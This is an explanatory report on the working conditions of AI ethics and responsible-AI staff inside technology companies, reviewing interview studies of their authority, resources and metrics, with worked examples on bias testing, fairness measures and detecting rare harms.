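# Working conditions of AI ethics and safety staff inside technology companies

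## Ethics staff in technology companies and the studies of them

Companies that build artificial intelligence employ people to improve the fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability of their systems. The industry calls this work responsible AI (RAI). Job titles are a poor guide to who does it, so "ethics staff" here means everyone a company pays to do responsible-AI work. The term excludes the alignment and safeguards teams at developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which form a separate group.

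Ethics staff mostly work on products that belong to other teams. A product team consists of the engineers and product manager who build a product and are responsible for its launch date and results. Ethics staff bring questions and measurements to that team. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) quotes a member of an ethics group that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work with.

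### Jobs and teams

Engineers and project managers make up a large part of the field. Of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, ten were product or project managers, nine were software, research or machine-learning engineers, and four were researchers. They also approached people in specialised jobs such as interface design. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found a wider range of roles, including people who did the work from jobs in law, policy, human resources, marketing and sales. These people described the work in the terms of their own professions, with lawyers speaking of governance guidelines and marketers of explaining what an algorithm does. Staff are generally highly qualified. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 24 of whom had a graduate degree, in subjects from computer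 science to the humanities.

Some companies put ethics staff in a dedicated responsible-AI team. Others place them in trust and safety, which handles abuse and harmful content on a platform, or in civic integrity, which handles elections and political manipulation. Ahlawat and colleagues also describe teams inside product or engineering divisions, for instance in the group that maintains machine-learning infrastructure. A central team can compare many products but needs each product team to give it access, while someone inside a product division hears about plans earlier and probably has a manager with launches to deliver. Metcalf, Moss and boyd's *Owning Ethics* (2019), an early study of Silicon Valley firms, reports that companies often had not decided whether the person in charge of ethics should answer to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, or an outward-facing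 one, such as the chief legal counsel.

### What they do in a week

A bias test compares how well a model works for different groups of people. Suppose a photo app labels 1,000 test images of lighter-skinned people and 200 of darker-skinned people, and gets 950 of the first group and 160 of the second right. Its overall accuracy is 92.5 per cent, but accuracy is 95 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 80 per cent for darker-skinned people. The tester measures this gap, works out its cause (often too few training images of one group) and proposes a remedy, such as collecting more data, relabelling existing data or leaving the feature out.

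Real tests are messier, partly because companies often do not know which users belong to which group. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed used language, region or postal code as a stand-in for group membership.

An impact assessment is a document that records what a system is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong and what the team has done about it. At the better-organised companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, the file that product teams submitted before release also included fairness metrics, task-specific evaluations and benchmark comparisons, and both ethics staff and senior leaders read it. A model card is a shorter document that summarises a model's intended use and measured performance. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, counts model cards among the dominant practices of AI ethics.

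Ethics staff also compile inventories of the models a company runs, recording the data behind each one and who maintains it, which can be hard to establish once the original developers have left. They build filters for harmful content that other teams can add to their own products, and they run red-team exercises, in which colleagues try to make a system misbehave. An election or a critical news story can interrupt all of this work for weeks.

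The job also involves a lot of talking. Metcalf and colleagues describe a woman with "ethics" in her job title at a firm that sells software to other companies. On a given day she might give a conference talk on ethical design, run a closed workshop for her counterparts at other firms, write an academic paper or review one of her employer's products. She had also worked on turning the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic clients.

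### How a product gets from idea to launch

A software product usually begins as a proposal. A product manager finds people and money for it and sets a date, and the team specifies the features. Engineers then gather and label data, train a model or adapt an existing one, and test whether it does the job. The team next makes a limited release, often as an A/B test in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The team compares how the two groups behave. If the results look good, it launches to everyone and starts on the next version.

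Many companies run this cycle in the style software engineers call agile, with small tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction. Ahlawat and colleagues report that product teams usually set goals for the next two weeks to three months. The first release is often a minimum viable product, the most basic version that works, and the title of their paper plays on this term.

An ethics review can happen at almost any point in this cycle, and its timing determines which remedies are available. While the product is still an idea, a reviewer can question its purpose or ask whether it needs AI at all. Before training, she can ask for different data. Once a trained model exists, using new data means retraining it, so the practical options shrink to measures around the model, such as content filters, warnings or a smaller audience. After launch, the company can monitor and patch the product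 or withdraw it.

Some companies have made responsible-AI review a fixed stage of release. Ahlawat and colleagues describe procedures with several checkpoints and named people who approve each one, especially for products that legal and policy teams have flagged as high-risk. One interviewee described it as one more review for product teams, alongside those for privacy, accessibility and security. A product may go to employees first, then to a small group of customers and only later to the public, so reviewers can require essential fixes at once and slower ones before the audience grows.

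### Backlash, principles and the first hires

Companies began creating these jobs in numbers in the late 2010s, after a run of scandals. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data harvested from Facebook profiles in election campaigns. Researchers and journalists had documented racial bias in facial recognition and in the software that scores a defendant's risk of fleeing before trial. Some technology workers objected publicly to building tools for warfare and immigration enforcement. The *Financial Times* chose "techlash" as the word to sum up 2018, and Congress called technology executives to testify.

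Companies and other bodies responded by publishing principles, which are short statements of commitment to values such as fairness and transparency. Rakova and colleagues cite one review that classified 74 sets of principles and another that found 84. Companies also hired ethics staff, and nearly all the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed gave outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors in a 2018 financial filing that AI products could raise ethical challenges that might hurt its revenue.

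Critics responded by accusing companies of "ethics washing", a term modelled on greenwashing. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, summarise the accusation that companies put forward voluntary principles to improve their reputation and avoid regulation, then go on behaving as before. This is a claim about motive, which is hard to establish from outside a company, or even from inside one with tens of thousands of employees. Sociologists of organisations have an older concept that does not depend on motive.

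### Decoupling

Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation has formally committed itself to and what its people do or achieve. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) sought to explain why organisations have elaborate formal structures of departments, policies and programmes when researchers kept observing that daily work did not follow them. They argued that organisations adopt many of these structures because the surrounding society expects them. A firm with a safety department looks responsible, which brings it resources and some protection from blame, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

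Such structures often get in the way of the work. Close inspection would document the mismatch between structure and work, so managers inspect lightly and leave goals vague, and staff settle practical matters informally among themselves. In Meyer and Rowan's account, the arrangement lasts without any need for cynicism because people inside and outside the organisation trust in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

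Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of gap. In a policy–practice gap, an organisation has a policy but its people do not carry it out. In a means–ends gap, they carry it out but it does not achieve its intended result. Ali and colleagues illustrate the theory with a school whose principal introduces a programme to improve teaching. If the principal is seldom in the classroom, the teachers may carry on as before, which is a policy–practice gap. If every teacher adopts the programme but the pupils learn no more than they did, there is a means–ends gap. The school may never notice this second gap if it gives little weight to its measures of achievement.

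The same distinction applies to a company whose policy requires a fairness test before every launch. If teams launch untested models, there is a gap between policy and practice. In the means–ends case, teams test every model and file every report but ship the models with the same gaps in accuracy, so users are no better off. Stricter enforcement would close the policy–practice gap but would not help users in the means–ends case.

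Bromley and Powell consider the means–ends gap the more common and more consequential of the two. As Ali and colleagues explain the argument, demands for transparency have made it embarrassing for organisations to ignore their own policies, so more organisations follow them, whether or not the policies work. The gap is most likely where outcomes are hard to measure, where staff champion a cause from outside the organisation, and where the organisation faces conflicting expectations. Ali and colleagues therefore consider AI ethics a good candidate for it. The gap also occurs in other fields. Schneckenberg and Truong, who reviewed research on innovation, point to firms that faithfully implement a research-and-development policy and still miss its goals. According to Bromley and Powell, organisations with this gap tend to become more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly and divert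 resources from their core goals.

### Owners, entrepreneurs and champions

Researchers have several names for the people who work in these gaps, and the names are not interchangeable. Metcalf and colleagues write of *ethics owners*. In corporate speech, to own a project is to hold responsibility for it across divisions, usually without doing all the work oneself, so an ethics owner is someone to whom the company has assigned ethics as a portfolio. (Their sample is a little looser than the term, since it includes people who had made ethics a personal mission.)

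Ali and colleagues use *ethics entrepreneur* to mean a staff member who must win changes by persuasion because the organisation gives her no formal right to require them. They adapted the phrase from the sociological term "institutional entrepreneur", a person who gathers allies and resources to establish a new way of doing things inside an existing institution. *Ethics entrepreneur* describes how a person has to work, so someone whose official role is ethics owner can also be one. She would stop being an ethics entrepreneur if her company gave her the power to block a launch.

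A volunteer champion takes up responsible AI work on top of another job, such as engineering or sales. Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did the work outside their official role. Ahlawat and colleagues note that security and privacy departments had used champions before, finding enthusiasts in other teams to try out new practices first. Volunteers are not strictly ethics staff, because nobody pays them for this work, but the interview studies include them, so the studies' figures describe a mix of staff and volunteers.

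### The core studies

Research on responsible AI in practice has grown, and a 2026 review covered 161 studies. Five publications from 2019 to 2024 look closely at the people involved and at what happens when they raise a concern. All five use interviews, mostly semi-structured ones, in which the interviewer works from a set list of questions but can follow up on an answer.

| Study | Year | Method | Sample | Who took part |
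|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 2019 | Interviews, with ethnographic fieldwork and analysis of texts | 17 people at companies with over 1,000 employees and a base in California | Mostly team leaders or principals with ethics in their remit; two outspoken tech workers without supervisory duties |
| Rakova and colleagues | 2021 | Interviews in late 2019; a workshop at a machine-learning conference | 26 people from 19 organisations on four continents, 21 of them in the US | Practitioners in eight job functions, 11 of them volunteers |
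| Ali and colleagues | 2023 | Interviews; about 40 hours of observation in 2022 | 25 people, after contact with over 150 | Mostly current or former ethics staff; four machine-learning workers without that focus |
| Widder and colleagues | 2023 | Survey, May to August 2022; follow-up interviews | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom gave interviews | Software engineers with ethical concerns about their work, in firms of all sizes |
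| Ahlawat and colleagues | 2024 | Interviews, February to July 2023 | 26 people at eight companies, all in the US | People who had done applied AI ethics work within three years: 21 full-time, five contractors or volunteers |

None of these studies used a random sample. Interviewers found people through their own networks and LinkedIn, then asked them for further names, a technique called snowball sampling. This suits a small field whose members are wary, but it cannot show what share of ethics staff has had a given experience. Widder and colleagues state that their survey, which people chose to answer, cannot show how common any concern is.

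Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached for interviews declined, citing non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four of the 25 who agreed refused to be recorded. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews and took notes in the rest. It is hard to tell which way the refusals bias the evidence, because people with the most to lose may have kept quiet and people with a grievance may have been the most willing to talk.

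Ali and colleagues did their 40 hours of observation at public talks, conferences and webinars, where people present their work to outsiders, and did not sit in on any launch meetings. Their accounts of what product teams do therefore come mainly from ethics staff, with the four machine-learning workers as a partial check. Widder and colleagues questioned software engineers, but about the engineers' own concerns and not their dealings with an ethics team.

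Some of the researchers also work in the industry they study. The paper by Rakova and colleagues has authors from Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and outside groups together, and one of Ali's co-authors works at Google Research. These ties probably helped the researchers get candid answers but also made them less detached from their subject.

The four studies that centre on responsible-AI work draw on 94 interviews in total. The interviewees are anonymous, so it is unclear how many of them worked at the same few large companies or took part in more than one study. Agreement among the four is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. The most recent interviews date from July 2023.

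## Authority to delay or change a product

Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed found product teams friendly. A doctoral student who had done ethics work at several companies said colleagues were always happy to help and take part. But the ethics staff lacked the formal authority to require a change to a product or stop its launch.

Ethics and safety staff can have expertise, influence or responsibility without the authority to delay or change a product. An analyst may be the only employee who knows how to measure whether a model treats women and men alike, yet the product team may be free to ignore her report. She can influence the product only as long as the team agrees with her. A company can also put her in charge of fairness, and blame her when the press reports on a biased product, without giving her any right to stop it. She has authority if she can still delay or change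 the product when the product team disagrees with her.

### Four grades of authority

Companies can grant this authority to different degrees. The grades in the table are a simplification, since a company might, for example, give its ethics staff a veto over facial recognition but only an advisory role in everything else.

| Grade | What ethics staff can do | What happens if the product team disagrees |
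|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Give advice when a product team asks for it | The team launches, and need not have asked |
| Mandatory consultation | Examine the product before launch, whether or not the team wants it | The team launches with the objection on file |
| Hold | Stop the launch until a senior person decides | The senior person decides |
| Veto | Refuse the launch | The launch does not happen |

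Suppose a company is two weeks away from launching a telephone system that lets patients book medical appointments by voice. An analyst on its ethics staff finds that the system fails on 6 per cent of calls from most patients but 18 per cent of calls from patients with strong foreign accents. The company expects 10,000 calls a week, 1,500 of them from patients with such accents, so the gap means 180 extra failed calls a week. Closing it would take eight weeks, because the team would have to gather and label more recordings and retrain the model. Engineers could also build a stopgap in one week that passes a call to a receptionist whenever the system is unsure of what it heard. This would catch many of the failures, but it would add to receptionist costs, and the product manager has promised savings.

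If consultation is optional, the analyst has probably not run the test, because nobody had to ask her. If a curious engineer on the team asks her anyway, she sends her result to the product manager. He might build the stopgap, or he might add accents to the list for the next version, in which case she can only keep asking.

If consultation is mandatory, the test takes place and the 18 per cent figure goes into the release file. The manager can still launch on the planned date, but the file will show that he knew about the fault. Some managers will build the stopgap to avoid that.

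If the analyst places a hold, the launch stops and the case goes to a vice-president. He can delay the product six more weeks for the retrained model, launch now and accept 1,080 extra failed calls while the model is retrained, or order the stopgap. He may well never hear of the problem, though, because the manager would rather build the stopgap than explain a late fault to his boss.

If the analyst has a veto, the manager has to satisfy her or give up the launch. She still cannot make him retrain the model. If nobody pays for the recordings, the system stays unfinished and all the patients keep waiting for a receptionist, including the majority it would have served well.

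Most of the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study described no formal process, so consulting them was optional. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If a product was a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. The committee had a veto if nobody could overrule it, and a hold otherwise.

### Why product managers have the power

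In Ali and colleagues' account, product managers have power because they control a project's staff time and money. Senior leaders set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and the product manager assembles the people and money to meet them. An ethics worker may need a new dataset, new labels for an old one, or a few days of an engineer's time to run a fairness test. If the company has set nothing aside for this, she has to ask the product manager for part of the project's budget, and any time she gets is taken from work the launch depends on.

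The timing then makes her request hard to grant. Product teams often came to ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when fixes had to be rushed or were no longer feasible. Interviewees had fond memories of joining projects that were still ideas, because their suggestions could shape the design. When a problem is found late, the manager who weighs it against the launch date is also responsible for meeting that date, and may depend on it for a promotion. A former employee of a large company told the researchers that nobody opposed her suggestions, but that the reply was more like "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

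Someone more senior could decide otherwise, but a former engineer and ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Sanna Ali, who conducted the interviews, described other cases in *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article published by Stanford's HAI institute, which partly funded the study. Ethics staff sometimes asked for a delay so that they could make a fix, and the manager in charge declined. She also reported that other products went out with no ethics review because the product team did not want one and the ethics staff could not insist.

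It is less clear why product teams consult ethics staff so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that companies treat ethics and product development as separate activities with separate purposes, which have little to do with each other until the end. Some managers may also not involve an ethics team early because they don't know one exists. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. That sample is far too small for a percentage, and the researchers leave the question to future work.

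A director at another large company knew about its fairness team but said he had never needed to consult it, although almost everything he oversaw required automation. He argued that small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch or after one, and attributed this to good management. Academics had criticised the company, including his division, several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues do not name the company, so outsiders cannot check whether he oversaw the criticised products.

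Product managers might describe this differently. Colleagues in security, accessibility, privacy and law also want changes, and choosing among these requests under a deadline is part of a product manager's job. Ali and colleagues' interviews, mostly with ethics staff, make it fairly clear that product managers were making the choices, but cannot show whether they chose badly.

### What happens to recommendations

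*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives some idea of how often companies ignore auditors' advice. The paper reports a survey of 152 people connected with AI auditing. It defines an AI audit as an evaluation of a system against specific criteria that ends in findings and recommendations. Of the respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit, some as employees of the company they audited, some as contractors, and some as outsiders such as journalists and academics.

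Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that were not implemented. This figure includes anyone who had even one recommendation ignored in their whole career, and a company may have good reasons to reject a particular proposal. The auditors' answers about what they lacked are more informative. Of the 43 who answered, 28 (65 per cent) lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, 23 (53 per cent) lacked the ability to require specific changes before deployment, and 22 (51 per cent) could not require changes to engineering practices.

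Only 12 of the 56 auditors were in-house, so these percentages mostly describe people who are not ethics staff. None of the in-house auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, while 58 per cent of the contractors and 50 per cent of the outsiders did. Employment seems to give auditors access to the system, but it does not obviously give them the power to change it, because in-house auditors also reported barriers that came from their employer's structure. An internal audit lead at a technology company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the best way to get an issue dealt with was for the press to report it.

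Internal reviews do sometimes lead a company to drop a product. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after a review found that it discriminated against women, a case that became public in 2018. Companies rarely publish internal audits, so similar decisions may have gone unreported, as may many cases in which a company refused to delay or change a product.

Engineers who work on the products face similar limits. Widder and colleagues surveyed and interviewed engineers and sorted their concerns by how much of the company's business each one called into question. The narrowest concerns were about bugs. One engineer reported a problem in software that simulated construction cranes, at a time when several crane accidents had made everyone nervous. His employer welcomed the report, investigated, and traced the problem to a data-entry error.

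Engineers had less success when they objected to features that someone had ordered on purpose. One engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, was working on software that rounded down a property's coordinates when deciding whether it qualified for insurance, which would have wrongly denied cover to some owners. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near the boundary, so that somebody would check them. The client told him she did not care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he did not do the work. Another engineer objected to an app that would track employees through their personal phones, and suggested switching off the tracking whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

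Some objections went beyond features to a whole product or the company's reason for existing. An engineer at a payday lender told the researchers that raising such a concern amounted to asking the founders to close the business. He and the insurance engineer both had technical skill and moral conviction, but what mattered was how much the remedy would cost the company and who had the right to refuse it.

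Engineers can withhold their own labour, and some of the people in the study did. One worked at a company whose policy was that nobody had to take part in military software projects. This gave employees a formal right to refuse the work, but no right to stop the product. Another engineer, who moved to a different project, said he had not killed the first one, only stopped contributing to it. But refusal can occasionally stop a product. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to fire him or write him up, because he would not risk patients' lives on a rushed update, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Two people believed that their resignations had ended or probably doomed the projects they left, one of them because nobody else on the project could write software well enough. Ethics staff usually have less of this leverage, since a product team can finish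 its work without them.

The University of Manchester's press release *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (September 2026) reports on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily named problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to build but felt unable to put into practice. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and blame deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking procedures and rewards for speed. The release does not state how many engineers were interviewed, and the researchers still plan to test the findings in a larger survey. The study suggests that some engineers still feel unable to act on the risks they recognise, but it does not show how common this is.

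*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, gives a somewhat more hopeful account. The developers had some authority to intervene in their systems for ethical reasons, and often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made. This is compatible with Widder and colleagues' findings. A developer who chooses which examples to train on, or how confident a model must be before it acts, makes decisions that nobody else may ever review. That freedom probably ends around the point where a choice would move a deadline or upset a client.

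### Staff, time and money

The right to stop a launch is of little use to a team without the time and resources to examine the product. In the case of the appointment system, the analyst could find the fault only because she had test recordings from patients with different accents and time to run them. The veto also did not come with money for the retraining.

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. They found more than 120 papers mentioning that responsible AI lacks organisational support compared with building and deploying AI systems, and they call this perhaps the most salient challenge in the field. The count is of papers rather than companies, and a paper in which one interviewee complained about priorities may count as much as a paper entirely about the problem.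 About 80 per cent of the papers include participants from the United States. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them no evident reason to exaggerate the neglect. The count is good evidence that the complaint is widespread, but it cannot show how large the shortfall is or whether it is shrinking.

One woman who had worked at several technology companies told Ali and colleagues that leaders must have given her team some support, or it would not have existed. The team still needed staff and time for tasks such as labelling data. For the auditors in the 2022 survey, the two biggest barriers were the cost of an audit and companies' unwillingness to have one.

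A company can also make a rule without giving staff the means to follow it. Deng and colleagues describe a small number of studies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it, so the testing remained improvised.

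A review team can quickly run out of capacity. Five reviewers who each need two weeks to examine a product properly could manage about 125 products a year, allowing for holidays. If the company launched 1,000 products and major updates a year, the team could examine one in eight. If it had to review everything, it would have to cut each review to an eighth of the time or keep product teams waiting, and with a queue that long it would soon lose whatever support it had among senior leaders.

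### Small teams, vetoes and avoidance

The director who had never consulted his fairness team was right that a small team cannot audit everything, but that does not justify his conclusion that he need not consult it at all. Most software changes carry little risk of unfair treatment, and a company could identify the risky ones before assigning reviewers.

Mandatory early impact assessments are meant to do this sorting. In the version that Ali described to Stanford HAI, the product team fills in an assessment when the product is still a new idea, and the ethics team reads it. If the product has a sensitive use, such as decisions on bail or sentencing, the two teams work out whether it could treat some groups unfairly. If it could, ethics staff take part in development from start to finish. If one in ten of the 1,000 launches in the example above had a sensitive use, the five reviewers would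 have 100 full reviews, which they could handle if reading the other 900 forms took little time.

Early assessment can also prevent a launch delay. A reviewer can't measure an accent gap before the system exists, but can ask the appointment team at the outset whose voices are in its training recordings and schedule a test for several months before launch. If the team needs more recordings, the product manager can still include them in the budget. Collecting them would delay the launch by six weeks if the team found the problem only two weeks beforehand.

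A stronger objection is that product managers who feared a veto could avoid the ethics team, describe a product in harmless terms or decline to collect data that would reveal a problem. Some of this already happens without a veto. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that companies or their lawyers preferred not to look for bias, because a company that finds a problem has to fix it and one that does not know about it may be easier to defend in court. The head of internal audit at a social media company thought the risk and compliance department was the safest place for the audit team but also the worst, because "everybody hates working with" that department. None of these studies compares companies with and without a veto for ethics staff, so the size of the effect is unknown.

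Making the assessment mandatory stops teams from skipping it, but does less about teams that take part without interest. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation that had set up templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. Project teams largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer said that she would use them only if she had to. Another team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist working through a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task. The study covers a single organisation in 2023, but the developer's remark supports making assessments mandatory, while the forms filled in afterwards show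 that compulsion can produce paperwork done only to demonstrate compliance.

Ali has the same worry. She told Stanford HAI that a product team might tick the steps it was willing to take and skip the ones that required hard thought. Her interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists for this reason. They did not expect a form to change a product, but they thought it could bring one to the attention of expert reviewers, who could then talk to the team. Many pointed to privacy and security as areas where formal checks had become normal.

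Better forms may help a little. Nahar and colleagues used a language model to replace generic examples of harm with short, surprising stories about systems like the participant's own. In a test with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI, those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and they named a wider range of harms. The experiment did not follow any product to launch, so it doesn't show whether these readers would have fixed more harms.

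For most products a hold is probably more practical than a veto. A manager who disagrees with a hold can appeal it, and so has less reason to hide the product from review. The ethics worker who raises the problem also does not have to be the person who cancels the launch. But the outcome then depends on the senior person who decides, and the team that could find no vice-president to speak up for it would have lost under a hold too.

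## How the work is measured and rewarded

A vice-president who settles a dispute over a launch has to weigh the cost of delay against any harm the ethics worker has identified. Technology companies track revenue and use closely, so they can usually estimate the cost of delay, but the harm is much harder to quantify. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed named the lack of metrics that capture the effect of their work as one of their biggest challenges.

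This complaint combines two problems that the interview studies tend not to separate. The first is judging whether the appointment line fails more often for some patients, and how much more is too much. The second is judging whether the analyst who found the fault, or the product manager who had to fix it, has done well this year. A company can solve either problem without the other. It could measure the accent gap precisely and still promote the manager for launching on time. Or it could have no fairness score and still reward the analyst because colleagues who had seen her work vouched for her. The state of the product is also a poor guide to her performance, because a manager may have turned down her good advice.

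### North Star metrics

A North Star metric is the one number by which a company or product team judges its success, such as revenue or monthly users. Teams also have narrower metrics of their own that should raise the main one. If a video app's North Star is hours watched, the team that picks the next video might be responsible for videos per visit, and the sign-up team for the share of visitors who open an account. Teams can then make most decisions themselves by running A/B tests and keeping the changes that raise their metric.

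Where staff are judged by product metrics, ethics work counts for little unless it improves one of them. People embedded in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to restate their work in terms of clicks, new users or churn, the rate at which customers leave. Some argued instead that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards, when the company's reputation has also suffered.

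Some product teams assumed that any fairness fix would make their model less accurate or cost them revenue. A man who worked in trust and safety told Ali and colleagues that he often met this fear, but that the suggested fixes did not make the models worse in practice. This is one person's account, with no figures to support it. Other fixes do cost revenue, because they work by getting people to use the product less.

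### "What's the threshold?"

Fairness toolkits are software packages that show how well a model works for different groups. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed used to recommend them to engineers, who would reply, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The question is sensible, because a table of accuracy figures by group doesn't show engineers when they have finished or help them schedule the work, as a target such as making a page load within two seconds would.

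Often there is no answer, partly because fairness has several measures, which can give conflicting results. Suppose a model decides who gets a loan, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 600 of them would repay; in group B, 300 would. In both groups, the model approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
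| Would repay, and approved | 540 of 600 | 270 of 300 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 40 of 400 | 70 of 700 |
| Approved in total | 580 (58%) | 340 (34%) |

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among the people who would repay. Here both rates are 90 per cent, so the model is fair by this measure. Disparate impact compares approval rates among everyone who applied. Group B's rate is 59 per cent of group A's, so the model fails any threshold near 80 per cent. To equalise the overall rates, the lender would have to reject people in group A who would repay, or lend to more people in group B who would not. Whether it should depends on why fewer people in group B can repay and whether a lender ought to make up for that, which the toolkit cannot settle. Deng and colleagues report that interview studies from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits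 but did not understand the difference between these two measures.

Even with a single measure, someone has to decide how large a gap is tolerable. The appointment system fails on 18 per cent of calls from patients with strong accents and 6 per cent of calls from others. If all patients currently wait twenty minutes for a receptionist, the system might still improve service for both groups, though less for patients with strong accents. People in Ali and colleagues' study struggled with whether lower accuracy for some groups is acceptable in a product that helps everyone, but some more than others.

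The law seldom sets a numerical threshold. A US hiring rule of thumb treats a selection method as suspect if one group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, and the engineers' 80 per cent may come from it. But that rule concerns who gets selected and has no bearing on error rates in speech recognition. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees hoped that regulators would set standards. Some also feared rules that treated every company alike, such as a requirement that all platforms collect demographic data about their users.

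Fairness is harder to measure in generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing among fixed answers. A loan model gives one of two answers, and the lender can later check whether people repaid. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners working on generative AI who struggle to define a fair output at all, because there are so many possible outputs and it is unclear which groups they affect.

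A company can choose a fairness threshold even though there is no right answer, just as governments set speed limits without knowing the exact speed at which driving becomes too dangerous. But someone with authority over the product should make that choice, because it determines how much unfairness to accept and what to spend on reducing it. Engineers ask ethics staff, most of whom lack that authority. If an ethics worker answers 85 per cent, she has made company policy on her own, and the team has a reason to stop there even if reaching 95 would have taken little extra work. If she answers that it depends, the team has no target to work towards.

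### Harm that did not happen

Much ethics work aims to prevent something, and it is hard to count events that did not occur. Testing a loan model is easier to measure because the test compares things that have happened or will happen soon.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had interned at a large company that depended on engagement, the time and activity people give to a platform. His team wanted to make the platform safer by slowing it down in places. To persuade the company, they had to find evidence linking the platform to real-world harm, strong enough to show that the company would lose more money if it left the platform alone than if it slowed it down. He saw no such evidence while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to looking for it.

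An invented example shows how hard the task was. Suppose a platform adds a short pause before people can share a post, and tests it for a month on 1 million users, with another 1 million as a comparison group. The comparison group spends an average of 200 minutes on the platform, and the group with the pause spends 199, or 0.5 per cent less.

To know whether this is a real fall or luck, the company compares it with the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. If individual users vary widely, with a standard deviation of 200 minutes, the standard error of the gap is

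√(200²/1,000,000 + 200²/1,000,000) = 0.28 minutes.

The fall of 1 minute is 3.5 times its standard error. Analysts conventionally treat a gap of about 2 standard errors or more as real, so the company can be confident that the pause reduces engagement.

Now count serious harms, say assaults that began with a threat on the platform. The comparison group has 10 cases and the group with the pause has 5. For rare and independent events, the variance of a count is roughly the count itself, so the standard error of the gap is

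√(10 + 5) = 3.9 cases.

The gap of 5 cases is only 1.3 standard errors. Tossing a coin 15 times would give a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 5 about 30 per cent of the time. The pause may have halved the number of assaults, but the company can't rule out chance.

A larger test would help. Suppose the pause really does halve the rate, and let *n* be the number of users in each group, in millions. The expected gap is 5*n* cases and its standard error is √(15*n*), so the gap measures

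5*n* / √(15*n*) = 1.29 √*n* standard errors.

Individual test results will vary around this expected value. For a result to exceed the conventional cut-off of 1.96 four times in five, the expected gap has to be 0.84 above the cut-off, or 2.80 standard errors. With *n* in millions of users per group, √*n* = 2.80 / 1.29 = 2.17, so *n* = 4.7. The company therefore needs about 4.7 million users in each group to detect a halving of serious harm, whereas 1 million was plenty to detect a half-per-cent fall in use.

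A platform with hundreds of millions of users could run that test. But the calculation assumes that the company hears of every assault. If it hears of only one in five, it needs five times as many users, about 23 million in each group. The calculation also assumes that the pause affects only the people who have it, but posts travel between the groups. Some harms also take years to appear.

Suppose the company ran the larger test anyway and confirmed the effect. Suppose also that it has 100 million users, earns $10 a year from each, and loses revenue in proportion to engagement. The pause then costs $5 million a year. It prevents 5 cases per million users per month, or 6,000 a year, so each assault prevented costs about $830. Most people would think that cheap. But the intern had to show that the company itself would lose more money without the change, and most of the cost of an assault falls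 on the victim, so even perfect evidence of the harm could fail to meet that requirement.

Much also depends on who has to produce the evidence. Ali and colleagues write that without evidence, the company kept favouring changes that raised engagement. If a team instead had to show that fast sharing did no more damage than slow sharing before switching it on, the same 10 cases against 5 would have left the pause in place.

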